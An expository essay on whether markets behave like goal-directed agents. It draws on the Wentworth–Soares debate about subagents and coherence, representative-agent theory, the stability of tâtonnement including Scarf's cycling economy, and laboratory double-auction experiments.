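An agent keeps its goal when its surroundings change, whereas a market converges to different prices when its customers' tastes change. If a market has a lasting goal, it must be something more abstract than a list of prices, such as satisfying traders' wants as much as possible. Defining that goal would require combining different traders' wants into a single ranking.

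### Weak and strong efficiency

John Wentworth, an independent AI-alignment researcher, looked for that ranking. He told Daniel Filan (2022), in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that two well-known ideas seemed to guarantee it. According to the efficient market hypothesis, financial markets give outsiders almost no opportunity to take money from them. According to a family of results called coherence theorems, a system that nobody can exploit acts as if it maximizes a utility function. Financial markets should therefore have a utility function, but Wentworth found that economists had already concluded that in general they don't.

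The reasoning fails because it confuses two kinds of efficiency. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it. A trader who will pay a penny to swap a mushroom for a pepper, and another penny to swap back, is not weakly efficient. A system is strongly efficient if it also takes every certain gain. Suppose a trader refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would have gained the trader one mushroom. A weakly efficient trader can refuse both, but a trader maximizing a utility function that values mushrooms cannot.

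*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) illustrates the difference with a committee that orders pizza and must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both, but they won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. No series of trades they accept can bring them back to a pizza they traded away, so they are weakly efficient. But no utility function describes their choices. Giving the two single-topping pizzas equal scores would not work, because an indifferent committee would swap one for the other if paid a penny, and this committee would not.

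The committee does have a potential function, a number that rises with every swap it accepts. One such function assigns 0 to plain pizza, 1 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 3 to both toppings. Exchanging the values for pepperoni and mushroom would work equally well, so their order doesn't reflect a preference between the two. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. It shows how a system could move steadily toward a stable state, as Flint's definition requires, without being able to rank all the states it might have reached.

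Wentworth argued that a market resembles a committee whose members each have a veto, because traders can refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. Traders also never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution of wealth and another. Prices and total holdings don't reveal that distribution, although it affects which trades the market will accept next.

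### A market with two traders

Filan asked for a numerical example, and Wentworth replied that it would be too messy to give on the spot. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later constructed one while arguing with Wentworth. Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice cares more about peppers, and ranks her holdings by the number of peppers times the square root of the number of mushrooms. Bob ranks his by the number of mushrooms times the square root of the number of peppers. An outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

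Suppose the market holds 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms in total, and one trader owns nearly all of both.

- If Alice is the rich one, the trade takes her from 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms to 55,000 and 10,000. Her score rises from about 4.2 million to 5.5 million, so she accepts.
- If Bob is the rich one, the same trade lowers his score from about 3.5 million to 2.3 million, so he refuses.

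The totals before and after are the same in both cases, so no ranking of totals can explain both decisions. A market can end up in either position by accident, given Foley's point about the order of trades.

These figures differ slightly from Soares's. He gave the rich Bob 120,000 peppers and, because of a calculus mistake, took the price to be 3 peppers per mushroom whichever trader was rich. With his holdings, a mushroom is worth 0.75 peppers to the rich Alice and 12 to the rich Bob, so the two markets would have different prices. If the market price really were 3, neither market would sell mushrooms for 2.5 peppers each.

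His broader claim, that two markets with the same price can respond differently, holds if the offer is larger. Suppose Alice has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms in one market, and Bob has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms in another. The price is now 3 peppers per mushroom in both. If an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, Alice accepts and Bob refuses. The price shows how many peppers each would trade for one more mushroom, but not how quickly that number changes as they give up thousands of mushrooms.

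### Why a crowd rarely acts like one consumer

Models of national economies often rely on a representative agent, an imaginary individual whose choices match those of a whole population. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argued that the idea "deserves a decent burial", because people who each maximize their own utility need not collectively act as a maximizer.

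To see why, suppose Alice and Bob have £300 between them, and peppers and mushrooms cost £1 each. Alice prefers to spend two-thirds of her money on peppers, and Bob prefers to spend one-third of his. If Alice has all the money, she buys 200 peppers and 100 mushrooms. If Bob has it all, he buys 100 peppers and 200 mushrooms. A single consumer with £300 and fixed tastes would buy the same basket each time.

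Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, recount how the economist W. M. Gorman worked out the exceptions in 1953. Total demand must depend only on total income, however people divide it:

D(P, y₁ + … + yₙ) = D₁(P, y₁) + … + Dₙ(P, yₙ)

Here P is the list of prices, y₁ to yₙ are the individual incomes, D₁ to Dₙ are what each person buys, and D is what the representative buys. The equation holds for every division of income only if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way. People may differ in the fixed amounts they buy, so Alice could always buy ten more peppers than Bob. But moving a pound from one to the other must leave total purchases unchanged.

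Kirman's other exception allows people's tastes to differ if each person divides spending in the same proportions at every income and everyone's share of total income never changes. If Alice and Bob always had half the money each, together they would spend half of it on each good, as one consumer might. But traders' incomes depend on the prices of what they own, so a change in prices usually changes their shares. Kirman doubts that many economists would find either exception plausible.

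Even when a representative consumer exists, it can be a poor guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which two people have fixed shares of income and a representative matches their combined choices exactly. The representative prefers one of two situations, but both people prefer the other. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if tastes are spread widely enough, total demand can look like that of one textbook consumer even when the individuals do nothing more rational than stay within their budgets. Orderly behaviour by a market is therefore weak evidence about the goals of the people in it, and weak evidence that the market has goals of its own.

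Jackson and Yariv prove a stricter result. A representative's utility from the average holding can equal a weighted average of everyone's utilities only if utility is linear in the goods, meaning that the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that two people, with equal weights, each get utility equal to the square root of what they own. If one has 100 units and the other has none, their average utility is 5. If they have 50 each, it is about 7.1. The average holding is 50 in both cases, so no function of the average holding can equal both.

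Jackson and Yariv's result and Gorman's both concern whether a total or an average can replace individual holdings or incomes. They rule out particular kinds of representative agent, but they don't rule out every utility function a market could have.

### Deals on the side

Soares suggested that a market might rank complete assignments of goods to people instead of totals. "Alice sells 10,000 mushrooms" and "Bob sells 10,000 mushrooms" would then be different outcomes, and a market could accept one and refuse the other without being inconsistent. This does answer the two-trader example. In terms of Flint's test, Wentworth had described the market with too few variables.

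Wentworth replied that a market would still miss some gains. Suppose an outsider offers a trade in which Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms, and then another in which Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be 2 peppers better off and Bob no worse off.

According to Soares, capable traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers. They could also agree in advance. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Both are better off if they promise before the toss to accept whichever offer comes. Wentworth objected that there is no common unit for adding Alice's utility to Bob's, so their utilities alone don't determine what the pair should do. Soares agreed and said the traders would also need some shared idea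 of a fair split.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and a co-author wrote that Soares had persuaded Wentworth that the 2019 essay was wrong, because it allowed for trade in goods but not for contracts. They return to the pizza example, with two people, John and David, who can each veto a swap. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, while John's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from one to the other by way of anchovy, because John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

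Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they both sign away their vetoes beforehand, David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

The contract needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. If they start with anchovy three times in four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, and he won't sign. The solution is for David to give up his veto with a probability of only one in three, while John always gives up his. They then have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time, and both averages rise by 0.25. The essay argues that people have a reason to keep signing such contracts until the group's preferences have no gaps that matter, at which point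 the group acts as a single utility maximizer.

The argument is informal and assumes that everyone expects the same offers. It also doesn't establish which utility function the group ends up with. That depends on how the members bargain, so two markets with the same traders could become agents with different goals.

Wentworth's remaining defence was that most existing systems don't make these deals. Traders in financial markets coordinate poorly, and the organs of a body, which compete for energy somewhat as traders compete for goods, can't negotiate side payments at all. Soares agreed that this describes many present-day systems, but he was mainly interested in very capable AI systems, which he expected to take free gains.

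*Why Not Subagents?* still challenges economists who deny that markets have a representative agent. If the gains are there, why has nobody become rich by arranging the missing contracts for a fee? The most likely answer is that the contracts often cost more than they would earn. A contract between two people about pizza is simple, but one covering the future trades of millions of strangers would have to allow for their different expectations, and each of them would have a reason to exaggerate how much a veto was worth.

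Data on national economies also suggest that many of these contracts are missing. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built a model economy of differing households that can't fully insure themselves through capital markets or finely adjust how much they work. To explain the model's total employment, consumption and wages as the choices of one household, they had to give that household tastes that were unstable or that broke the usual assumption of diminishing returns. Economists often have the same problem with U.S. data. We would expect unstable tastes if shifts in the distribution of wealth were changing aggregate choices, though the limits on working hours may explain part of the result.

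## When theory says prices converge

Equilibrium can be a market's target only if prices reach it. Lange assumed in the 1930s that they would. Economists proved it for one broad class of markets in the late 1950s, but in 1960 an economist described a three-trader market in which prices cycle forever. Whether prices settle depends largely on how people combine goods and on whether their incomes change along with prices.

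### Tâtonnement as an equation

Tâtonnement becomes an equation once someone specifies how fast prices react. The simplest version is

dpⱼ/dt = zⱼ(p)

Here pⱼ is the price of good j, p is the list of all prices, and zⱼ(p) is the excess demand for good j at those prices. If buyers want 5 more units than are available, the price rises at a rate of 5 per unit of time. Other versions replace zⱼ with any continuous function of it that has the same sign, so some prices can react faster than others.

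Prices move smoothly in this equation, which rules out the growing swings that large price steps caused in the earlier market for one good. If prices still fail to settle, the cause must be how the markets for different goods affect one another.

Most of the theory concerns people whose income is the market value of the goods they own. Doubling every price doubles both their incomes and their costs, so only relative prices matter. The excess demands, each multiplied by its price, sum to zero (Walras's law) because everyone plans to spend exactly what they expect to earn.

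In tâtonnement, nobody trades until every excess demand is zero. Until then, people only announce what they would buy and sell at the current prices. Real people trade while prices are still moving, and Foley argued that these early trades affect where prices end up. In *The Stability of General Equilibrium*, Franklin Fisher (1975) asked, if everyone in the model takes prices as given, "who changes the price?" The usual answer is an imaginary auctioneer, whom Fisher called "at best an inconvenient fiction".

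An auctioneer is also a problem for anyone who wants to show that a market converges without a centre. Each price responds only to the excess demand for its own good, so a separate clerk could set each price without knowing anybody's tastes. But someone would still have to delay all trading until the last clerk had finished. *Convergence of Tâtonnement in Fisher Markets* (Avigdor-Elgrabli, Rabani and Yadgar, 2015) notes that economists now tend to regard tâtonnement as a model of central planning, which is how Lange used it. The paper suggests that it might suit cloud computing, where one company can make everybody follow the rule.

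### When goods are substitutes

Goods are gross substitutes if a rise in the price of any one of them increases demand for all the others, as a rise in the price of tea might increase demand for coffee. Arrow, Block and Hurwicz (1959), in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II*, proved that if all goods are gross substitutes, tâtonnement converges from any starting prices. The result holds for every continuous adjustment rule that raises a good's price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand.

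Suppose the equilibrium prices of tea, coffee and cocoa are 2, 4 and 6, and their current prices are 3, 5 and 6. Tea is 50 per cent above its equilibrium price, coffee is 25 per cent above, and cocoa is at equilibrium.

Suppose tea, coffee and cocoa are in equilibrium at prices of 2, 4 and 6, but tea now costs 3, coffee costs between 4 and 6, and cocoa costs 6. Only relative prices matter, so 3, 6 and 9 would also be an equilibrium. Compared with those prices, tea costs the same but coffee and cocoa are cheaper, so people want less tea than there is and its price falls. Compared with 2, 4 and 6, cocoa costs the same but tea and coffee are more expensive, so people want more cocoa than there is and its price rises. The good whose price is highest relative to its equilibrium price always gets cheaper and the one whose price is relatively lowest always gets more expensive, so the gap between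 them shrinks until prices are in the ratio 2 to 4 to 6.

That gap is a potential function, which economists usually call a Lyapunov function. In *Stability of Equilibrium and the Value of Positive Excess Demand*, McKenzie (1960) used a different one, the total value of all shortages at current prices. He proved convergence under the slightly weaker assumption that a rise in one price never reduces demand for any other good.

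Even this weaker assumption is demanding, because when cars become more expensive, people buy less petrol, and when left shoes do, people buy fewer right ones. According to Franklin Fisher, in most of the cases that Arrow, Block and Hurwicz managed to prove, total demand also obeys a consistency rule, at least when comparing equilibrium with other prices. Under this rule, a consumer who picks one basket when they could have afforded another never picks the other when they could still afford the first. It is reasonable to expect this of one person, but by Kirman's argument against the representative agent, there is no reason to expect it of consumers as a group.

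But tâtonnement did converge in every case the three economists could work out, and Franklin Fisher reports that they then conjectured that it always does.

### Markets with fixed budgets

Convergence is easier to prove if incomes don't depend on prices. In a Fisher market, named after the American economist Irving Fisher, the supply of each good is fixed and each buyer has a fixed amount of money to spend. In equilibrium, each buyer gets the best basket they can afford and every good sells out. Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2021), in *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria*, mention that Fisher computed such prices in the 1890s with a hydraulic machine.

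Take a market with one unit of each of two goods, which buyers can divide as finely as they like. Buyer A has 10 to spend and always puts 70 per cent into good 1 and 30 per cent into good 2. Buyer B has 20 and puts 25 per cent into good 1 and 75 per cent into good 2. Together they spend 7 + 5 = 12 on good 1 and 3 + 15 = 18 on good 2, whatever the prices. Demand for good 1 is therefore 12/p₁ units, and the excess demands are

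z₁ = 12/p₁ − 1 and z₂ = 18/p₂ − 1

Both are zero only when the prices are 12 and 18. This market has the potential function

φ = p₁ + p₂ − 12 ln p₁ − 18 ln p₂

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p₁ rises slightly, φ changes at the rate 1 − 12/p₁, which is exactly −z₁. In the same way, its rate of change with p₂ is −z₂. The pair of rates is the gradient of φ, and it points in the direction in which φ rises fastest. Tâtonnement moves prices in the direction of excess demand, which is straight downhill. Over time φ falls at the rate z₁² + z₂², so it stops falling only when both markets clear. The surface is also convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so it has no second valley where prices could get stuck.

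Prices that change in steps also converge here if the steps are not too large. In the table below, the prices start at 20 and 10, and each price changes at every step by half the price times its excess demand.

| Step | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | −47.40 |
| 1 | 16 | 14 | −50.77 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | −51.58 |
| 3 | 13 | 17 | −51.78 |
| Limit | 12 | 18 | −51.85 |

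This market passes Flint's test easily. The variables are the two prices, the target is a single point that anyone can calculate from the budgets and tastes, and the basin contains every pair of positive prices. If someone changes a price halfway through, the process recovers as Flint's square-root program does. A price of zero is outside the basin under the rule used in the table, because zero times any excess demand is still zero. Avigdor-Elgrabli and colleagues say that their convergence proofs need only small changes to allow for slight errors in the price adjustments or in the buyers' responses.

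The market is also retargetable. If B's budget rises to 40, total spending becomes 7 + 10 = 17 on good 1 and 3 + 30 = 33 on good 2, and prices go to 17 and 33. The clerks don't need to know about the new budget, because they respond only to the shortage of both goods. A spends as before but now gets 41 per cent of good 1 instead of 58 per cent.

The same method works for tastes that are harder to analyze. Goktas and colleagues prove that minus excess demand is the gradient of a convex potential in every Fisher market whose buyers have continuous, concave and homogeneous utility functions. Concave means roughly that extra goods never become more valuable as a buyer gets more, and homogeneous here means that doubling a basket doubles its utility. Where the potential has a kink, it has no single gradient, and each possible excess demand corresponds to one of the slopes there. These utility functions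 include those of buyers who want left and right shoes only in pairs, so a Fisher market can converge without gross substitutes. A potential can also exist for drivers choosing routes on congested roads.

### When a market only gets close

In a linear Fisher market, each unit of a good is worth the same to a buyer however many they already have. Buyers therefore spend their whole budget on whatever gives the most value for money, and a tiny change in price can make them switch completely. The potential is still convex, but it has kinks, and prices that change in fixed steps can keep overshooting the minimum.

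*On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (Nan, Gao and Kroer, 2024) gives an example with one buyer, who has a budget of 1 and likes two goods equally. There is one unit of each good, and the equilibrium price of each is 0.50. Suppose prices start at 0.50 and 0.51, and each step changes a price by 0.01 times the good's excess demand. The buyer spends the whole budget on the first good because it is cheaper, so demand for it is 2 units. Its price rises to 0.51, while the price of the second good, which the buyer doesn't buy, falls to 0.50. The buyer then switches to the second good, and the two prices continue to swap at every step.

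Nan and colleagues prove that the outcome is not much worse than this if the steps are small enough and prices don't start too low. Their bound on the squared distance between prices and equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a floor, and smaller steps lower the floor. Larger steps bring prices close sooner but leave them further off in the end. The same happened in their simulations, including one of a market built from film ratings, with each film as a good and each reviewer as a buyer. The market still counts as an optimizing system in Flint's terms, because its target set is a small region around the equilibrium.

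Prices reach the exact equilibrium if the adjustment steps shrink suitably over time. Nan and colleagues mostly keep the step size fixed because economists usually treat the speed of adjustment as a fixed feature of the market.

In *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium*, Chen, Jiang and So (2025) reach the exact equilibrium prices in a finite number of steps. Their process adjusts prices in response to a forecast of excess supply instead of its current level, and a separate calculation then converts nearly correct prices into correct ones. They describe this as the first guarantee of exact convergence for a price-adjustment method in these markets, although Nan and colleagues had already pointed out that prices converge to equilibrium in the limit if the adjustment steps shrink. The conversion step is useful for computing an equilibrium,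 but ordinary markets seem to have nothing that corresponds to it.

### Scarf's three traders

The conjecture that tâtonnement always converges did not last long. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, described an economy with three goods and three people who trade what they own:

- Trader 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts.
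- Trader 2 owns one unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts.
- Trader 3 owns one unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts.

Trader 1's income is p₁, and a pair made up of one unit each of goods 1 and 2 costs p₁ + p₂, so trader 1 wants p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each. Working out the others' demands in the same way and subtracting the one unit available of each good gives

z₁ = p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

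z₂ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) − p₃/(p₂ + p₃)

z₃ = p₂/(p₂ + p₃) − p₁/(p₃ + p₁)

All three are zero only when the three prices are equal. Under tâtonnement, however, two quantities never change. One is the sum of the squared prices, which changes at the rate 2(p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + p₃z₃), and this is zero by Walras's law. The other is the product of the prices, p₁p₂p₃. It changes at the rate

p₂p₃z₁ + p₁p₃z₂ + p₁p₂z₃

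Two of the terms in this expression are divided by p₁ + p₂. Together they come to p₃(p₁² − p₂²)/(p₁ + p₂), which simplifies to p₃(p₁ − p₂). The other terms pair up in the same way, so the whole expression equals

p₃(p₁ − p₂) + p₁(p₂ − p₃) + p₂(p₃ − p₁)

Multiplied out, everything cancels and leaves zero.

If prices start at 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 6 and their product is 2. Three equal prices with the same sum of squares would each be about 1.41, and their product would be about 2.83. The product can't change, so the prices never reach those values. They move around a closed loop, from 1, 1 and 2 to 2, 1 and 1, then to 1, 2 and 1, and back to 1, 1 and 2.

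This happens because nothing pulls a price back. If good 1 becomes slightly more expensive than the others, trader 3 buys less of it, but trader 1, who owns it, is now richer and keeps more of it, so the two effects cancel. Trader 1 also wants more of good 2, so its price begins to rise, and trader 3 wants less of good 3, so its price begins to fall.

This market fails Flint's test for an optimizing system, as the satellite does in *The ground of optimization*. If someone raises the third price from 2 to 3, prices follow a wider loop from then on and don't return to the old one. The starting prices alone determine the loop, so no loop is a target, and prices don't tend towards the equilibrium either.

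Scarf also built examples in which the traders are more willing to substitute one good for another. Prices that start near equilibrium in these examples move away from it, but they can't fall all the way to zero, so they settle into a limit cycle. Unlike the loops in the simpler economy, a limit cycle attracts nearby prices, so the market would pass Flint's test with the cycle as its target. Yet supply would never match demand for all the goods at once. Someone who checks only whether a market has an attractor could count such a market as a success for the theory of equilibrium.

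In the examples with limit cycles, prices still never settle when tastes and holdings change slightly. Scarf concluded that "instability is a relatively common phenomenon", but he was less sure what this meant for real markets. Such cycles might occur in practice and even contribute to business cycles. Or the price equation might be wrong, since it leaves out saving and interest, or real people's tastes and holdings might not be the kind that cause instability. Experimenters have since had people trade in versions of his economy.

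It is tempting to blame the fixed pairs of goods, but they aren't enough to cause the trouble. Give Scarf's traders the same tastes and a fixed budget of 1 each, and let them buy the three goods from outside sellers. This is now a Fisher market, with the convex potential

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − ln(p₁ + p₂) − ln(p₂ + p₃) − ln(p₃ + p₁)

and from any positive start all three prices go to 1. In the original economy, every price change also makes one trader richer, and that trader's spending pushes the other prices around.

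This suggests that prices are more likely to converge if people start out owning roughly what they will end up with, because a price change then makes less difference to anyone's wealth. *Robust Stability* makes a similar argument. But starting closer to the final holdings doesn't make prices converge in Scarf's simplest economy. If each trader starts with three-quarters of a unit of their own good and a quarter of the other good they want, every excess demand is exactly half what it was, so prices follow the same loops at half the speed.

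### Why there is no general guarantee

In a series of papers between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that no mild condition met by all reasonable consumers would exclude economies like Scarf's. Their theorem covers any continuous excess demand functions that depend only on relative prices and satisfy Walras's law. For any such functions, some group of ordinary utility-maximizing consumers, with suitable tastes and holdings, has exactly those excess demands in total, at least while no good is nearly free. The group needs no more consumers than there are goods.

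In tâtonnement, Walras's law keeps prices at the same distance from zero, so with three goods they move on part of the surface of a sphere. We can draw excess demand as an arrow at each point on the surface, showing where prices go next. According to the theorem, for almost any smooth pattern of arrows, including loops and spirals, there is some set of sensible consumers that produces it. With four or more goods, prices can also move chaotically, which means that they never repeat and tiny differences at the start become large. If we assume only that everybody is rational, we can therefore conclude almost nothing about whether prices settle.

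With only two goods, the surface shrinks to an arc, and prices can only move back and forth along it, so they can't circle. A good that is almost free is normally in shortage, which pushes prices away from the ends. They must therefore come to rest somewhere in between, and Scarf lists two goods among the special cases known to converge. There may be several resting places, however, and the starting prices can determine which one the market reaches. Textbook diagrams of supply and demand usually show one good at a time, which may be partly why convergence seems so obvious.

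Given the theorem, anyone who claims that a market converges needs evidence about the particular people and goods in it. Such evidence can be enough, as in Fisher markets, where budgets don't change with prices and so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem doesn't imply that real markets are unstable, or even that unstable ones are common, because the consumers who produce a strange pattern of arrows may have tastes and holdings that no real person has.

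Franklin Fisher recalls a prominent economist telling him that stability was not worth studying, because the economy is obviously stable and, if it isn't, economists are all wasting their time. Fisher replied that the issue is whether the theory is stable. If prices do settle in practice but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will, economists still have to explain why they settle.

### Trading before prices settle

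One possible explanation is that real markets don't follow tâtonnement. By the 1960s economists had begun to build models in which people traded while prices were still moving, and they found that sensible rules about trading could replace restrictions on tastes. Franklin Fisher describes two of these trading processes.

In the Edgeworth process, a group of people trade whenever all of them can gain at current prices. Nobody accepts a loss, so the total utility of what people hold rises with every trade and serves as a potential function. The weakness is that the only mutually beneficial trade may be a complicated swap among a great many people who have no way of finding one another.

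The Hahn process relies on a weaker assumption, that markets are organized well enough for willing buyers and sellers of the same good to find each other quickly. Everyone still unable to trade a good is then on the same side of its market. If apples are short, only buyers are left unsatisfied and the price rises, while in a surplus only sellers are left and the price falls. Either way, the price moves against the people who haven't yet managed to trade, so their plans become worth less. The total utility that people hope to reach therefore falls until everyone's plans are compatible.

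Both processes can converge in markets where tâtonnement cycles, and neither requires gross substitutes. But Foley's point about early trades applies to both, so the only target we can name in advance is that people will have no worthwhile trades left. This target is much less specific than the prices of 12 and 18 in the Fisher market.

The Hahn process also depends on people being able to pay. Someone who wants bananas and has only apples to offer can't buy them if nobody wants apples, even if banana sellers are easy to find. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn added money to the model to deal with this, but they could prove convergence only by assuming that nobody ever runs out of it, so the proof doesn't cover a market in which many people go broke while prices are adjusting. Franklin Fisher thought the assumption very strong but saw no way to do without it.

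## What prices do in laboratory markets

Economists can't easily tell whether the price of wheat has reached equilibrium, because they don't know the most that each buyer would have paid or the least that each seller would have accepted. In laboratory markets, they set those numbers themselves by giving each buyer a private value for a unit of an imaginary good and each seller a private cost. A buyer with a value of $3 who pays $2 earns $1, and a seller with a cost of $1 who receives $2 also earns $1. The experimenter can work out the equilibrium price from the full list of values and costs before anyone trades, but the traders can't, because each sees only their own number.

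People usually trade these goods in a continuous double auction. Buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time. Everyone sees every offer, and a trade takes place as soon as somebody accepts one. Most financial exchanges work this way. Unlike tâtonnement, the double auction has no auctioneer, and people trade while prices are still moving.

### Markets for a single good

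In the 1940s, Edward Chamberlin ran a market in his Harvard classroom where students walked around and bargained in pairs. Prices were erratic. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) instead had traders make every offer to the whole room, and reopened the market several times with the same values and costs so they could learn from earlier periods. In eight of Smith's ten tests, prices moved strongly towards equilibrium. The table shows average prices in two of these eight tests and in the two exceptions.

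| Test | Equilibrium price | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | $2.00 | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 |
| No seller has a cost above $4 | $10.75 | $5.29 | $7.17 | $9.06 | $10.90 |
| All sellers have the same cost | $3.10 | $3.53 | $3.37 | $3.32 | $3.32 |
| Only sellers can name prices | $2.25 | $2.50 | $2.20 | $2.12 | $2.12 |

In the second row, every seller would have accepted $4, but competition among buyers drove the price up to nearly $11. In the third row, sellers would have earned nothing at the equilibrium price, and they held out for about 20 cents more. When Smith later repeated this design with real money and a 5-cent bonus per trade, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10. In the last row, some buyers overpaid early and then refused high offers, while sellers undercut one another. Prices moved back towards equilibrium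 once buyers could make offers too.

Smith also tested whether prices would adjust when the equilibrium changed. Partway through one experiment, he gave the buyers new values that raised the equilibrium price from about $3.13 to $3.45. The traders could guess that something had changed, but nobody told them what. The average price overshot to $3.68 in the next period, then fell to $3.52.

These markets have a potential function, which is the total traders would gain if each could trade as much as they liked at a given price. It is lowest at equilibrium. In the market from earlier sections that settles at 20, the total at price p is 2(p − 20)² above its minimum, or 200 above it at a price of 30. Traders can't gain all of this total, because at a price of 30 many sellers can't find a buyer. As in the Hahn process, the quantity that falls is what people hope to gain. Smith found that the total's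 excess over its minimum was better than excess demand at predicting that prices would stop moving at equilibrium.

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, checked these findings on a much larger scale. They used data from about 2,000 classroom experiments on trading and bargaining that teachers had run on MobLab, a commercial platform. The double auctions alone covered 9,023 trading periods. In the most common design, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and the theory predicted 13 trades at a price between 110 and 114.

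Across all the designs, prices started about 15 per cent above equilibrium on average and converged to less than 2 per cent above it. Traders made about 10 per cent fewer trades than predicted. Closing prices hardly differed between the ten countries and regions in the data, although students' offers in the bargaining experiments varied between them.

Prices varied a lot between trades, and individual trades typically missed the equilibrium price by 28 per cent. Efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain, averaged 81.5 per cent, and only 69.5 per cent among community college students. Most classes played one or two periods, and most students earned no money from their trades. Lin and colleagues estimate that efficiency would level off at about 92 per cent with more practice.

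The sample may also favour convergence. Teachers often run these experiments to demonstrate equilibrium, and none of them chose a well-known design that divides the gains very unequally, which makes prices converge more slowly. Several of the researchers had worked for MobLab or owned part of it. But their results agree with those of earlier laboratory studies, so I see little reason to doubt that prices in simple double auctions converge.

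### Traders who bid at random

People in these experiments try to make money and learn from what they see. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced them with programs that did neither. The programs made random bids and offers, except that they could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. Efficiency was close to 100 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the auction's structure rather than from the traders' motives or intelligence.

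A small example shows how random bidding can be efficient. Suppose three buyers have values of 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 7. Equilibrium is any price between 5 and 7, at which the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. Their total gain is 18 − 6 = 12. They would gain the same total if one pair traded at 9 and the other at 4, because a price only divides the gain between buyer and seller. The total falls only if the wrong people trade. If all six trade, it is 23 − 13 = 10. This is fairly unlikely with random bids, because the buyer with a value of 5 is outbid whenever a rival bids more than 5, and the seller with a cost of 7 is undercut whenever a rival asks less than 7.

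Efficient trading therefore doesn't require prices to converge. Gode and Sunder reported that prices did converge, but Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, showed that they swing widely and start swinging again in every new period. The standard deviation of prices within a typical period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. By Flint's test, the random market reaches its target if we describe it by who ends up with the goods, but not by prices.

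A little learning makes a big difference to prices. Steven Gjerstad had earlier tested programs that used recent bids and trades to estimate how likely each offer was to succeed, and chose the one with the highest expected profit. Their prices had a standard deviation of 1.74, almost the same as people's. The classroom data are also consistent with learning. Within a period, students' prices tended to jump up and down much as random bidders' do, but the range narrowed from one period to the next, which random bidding can't explain.

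Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that the auction produces the efficiency. Gode and Sunder described their restriction, which kept programs from trading at a loss, as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A real exchange can stop people from spending money they don't have, but it can't stop them from paying more than a good is worth to them, because that value is private. The traders themselves refuse to trade at a loss, which economists call individual rationality. Random programs without the restriction did not trade efficiently.

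This criticism seems right, but avoiding losses still takes very little rationality. The auction's rules matter too. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, noticed that Gode and Sunder cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after every trade, which gave each program many chances to draw a better number. In simulations with 200 traders, average efficiency was 91 per cent with this rule, but only 50 per cent when offers stayed in place and each trader had a single chance to make one. Cancelling only some of the offers also worked well.

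### Scarf's economy with real people

In the markets described so far, a trader's value for the good doesn't depend on how rich they are. Scarf's economy is different because incomes change with prices. Theory predicts that tâtonnement in this economy either converges or cycles, depending on who owns what at the start. Real people might have avoided the cycles, since they trade before prices settle and can learn from experience.

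Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, had people trade in versions of this economy by double auction. Average prices converged in the versions where theory predicted convergence, and orbited in the predicted direction where it predicted orbits.

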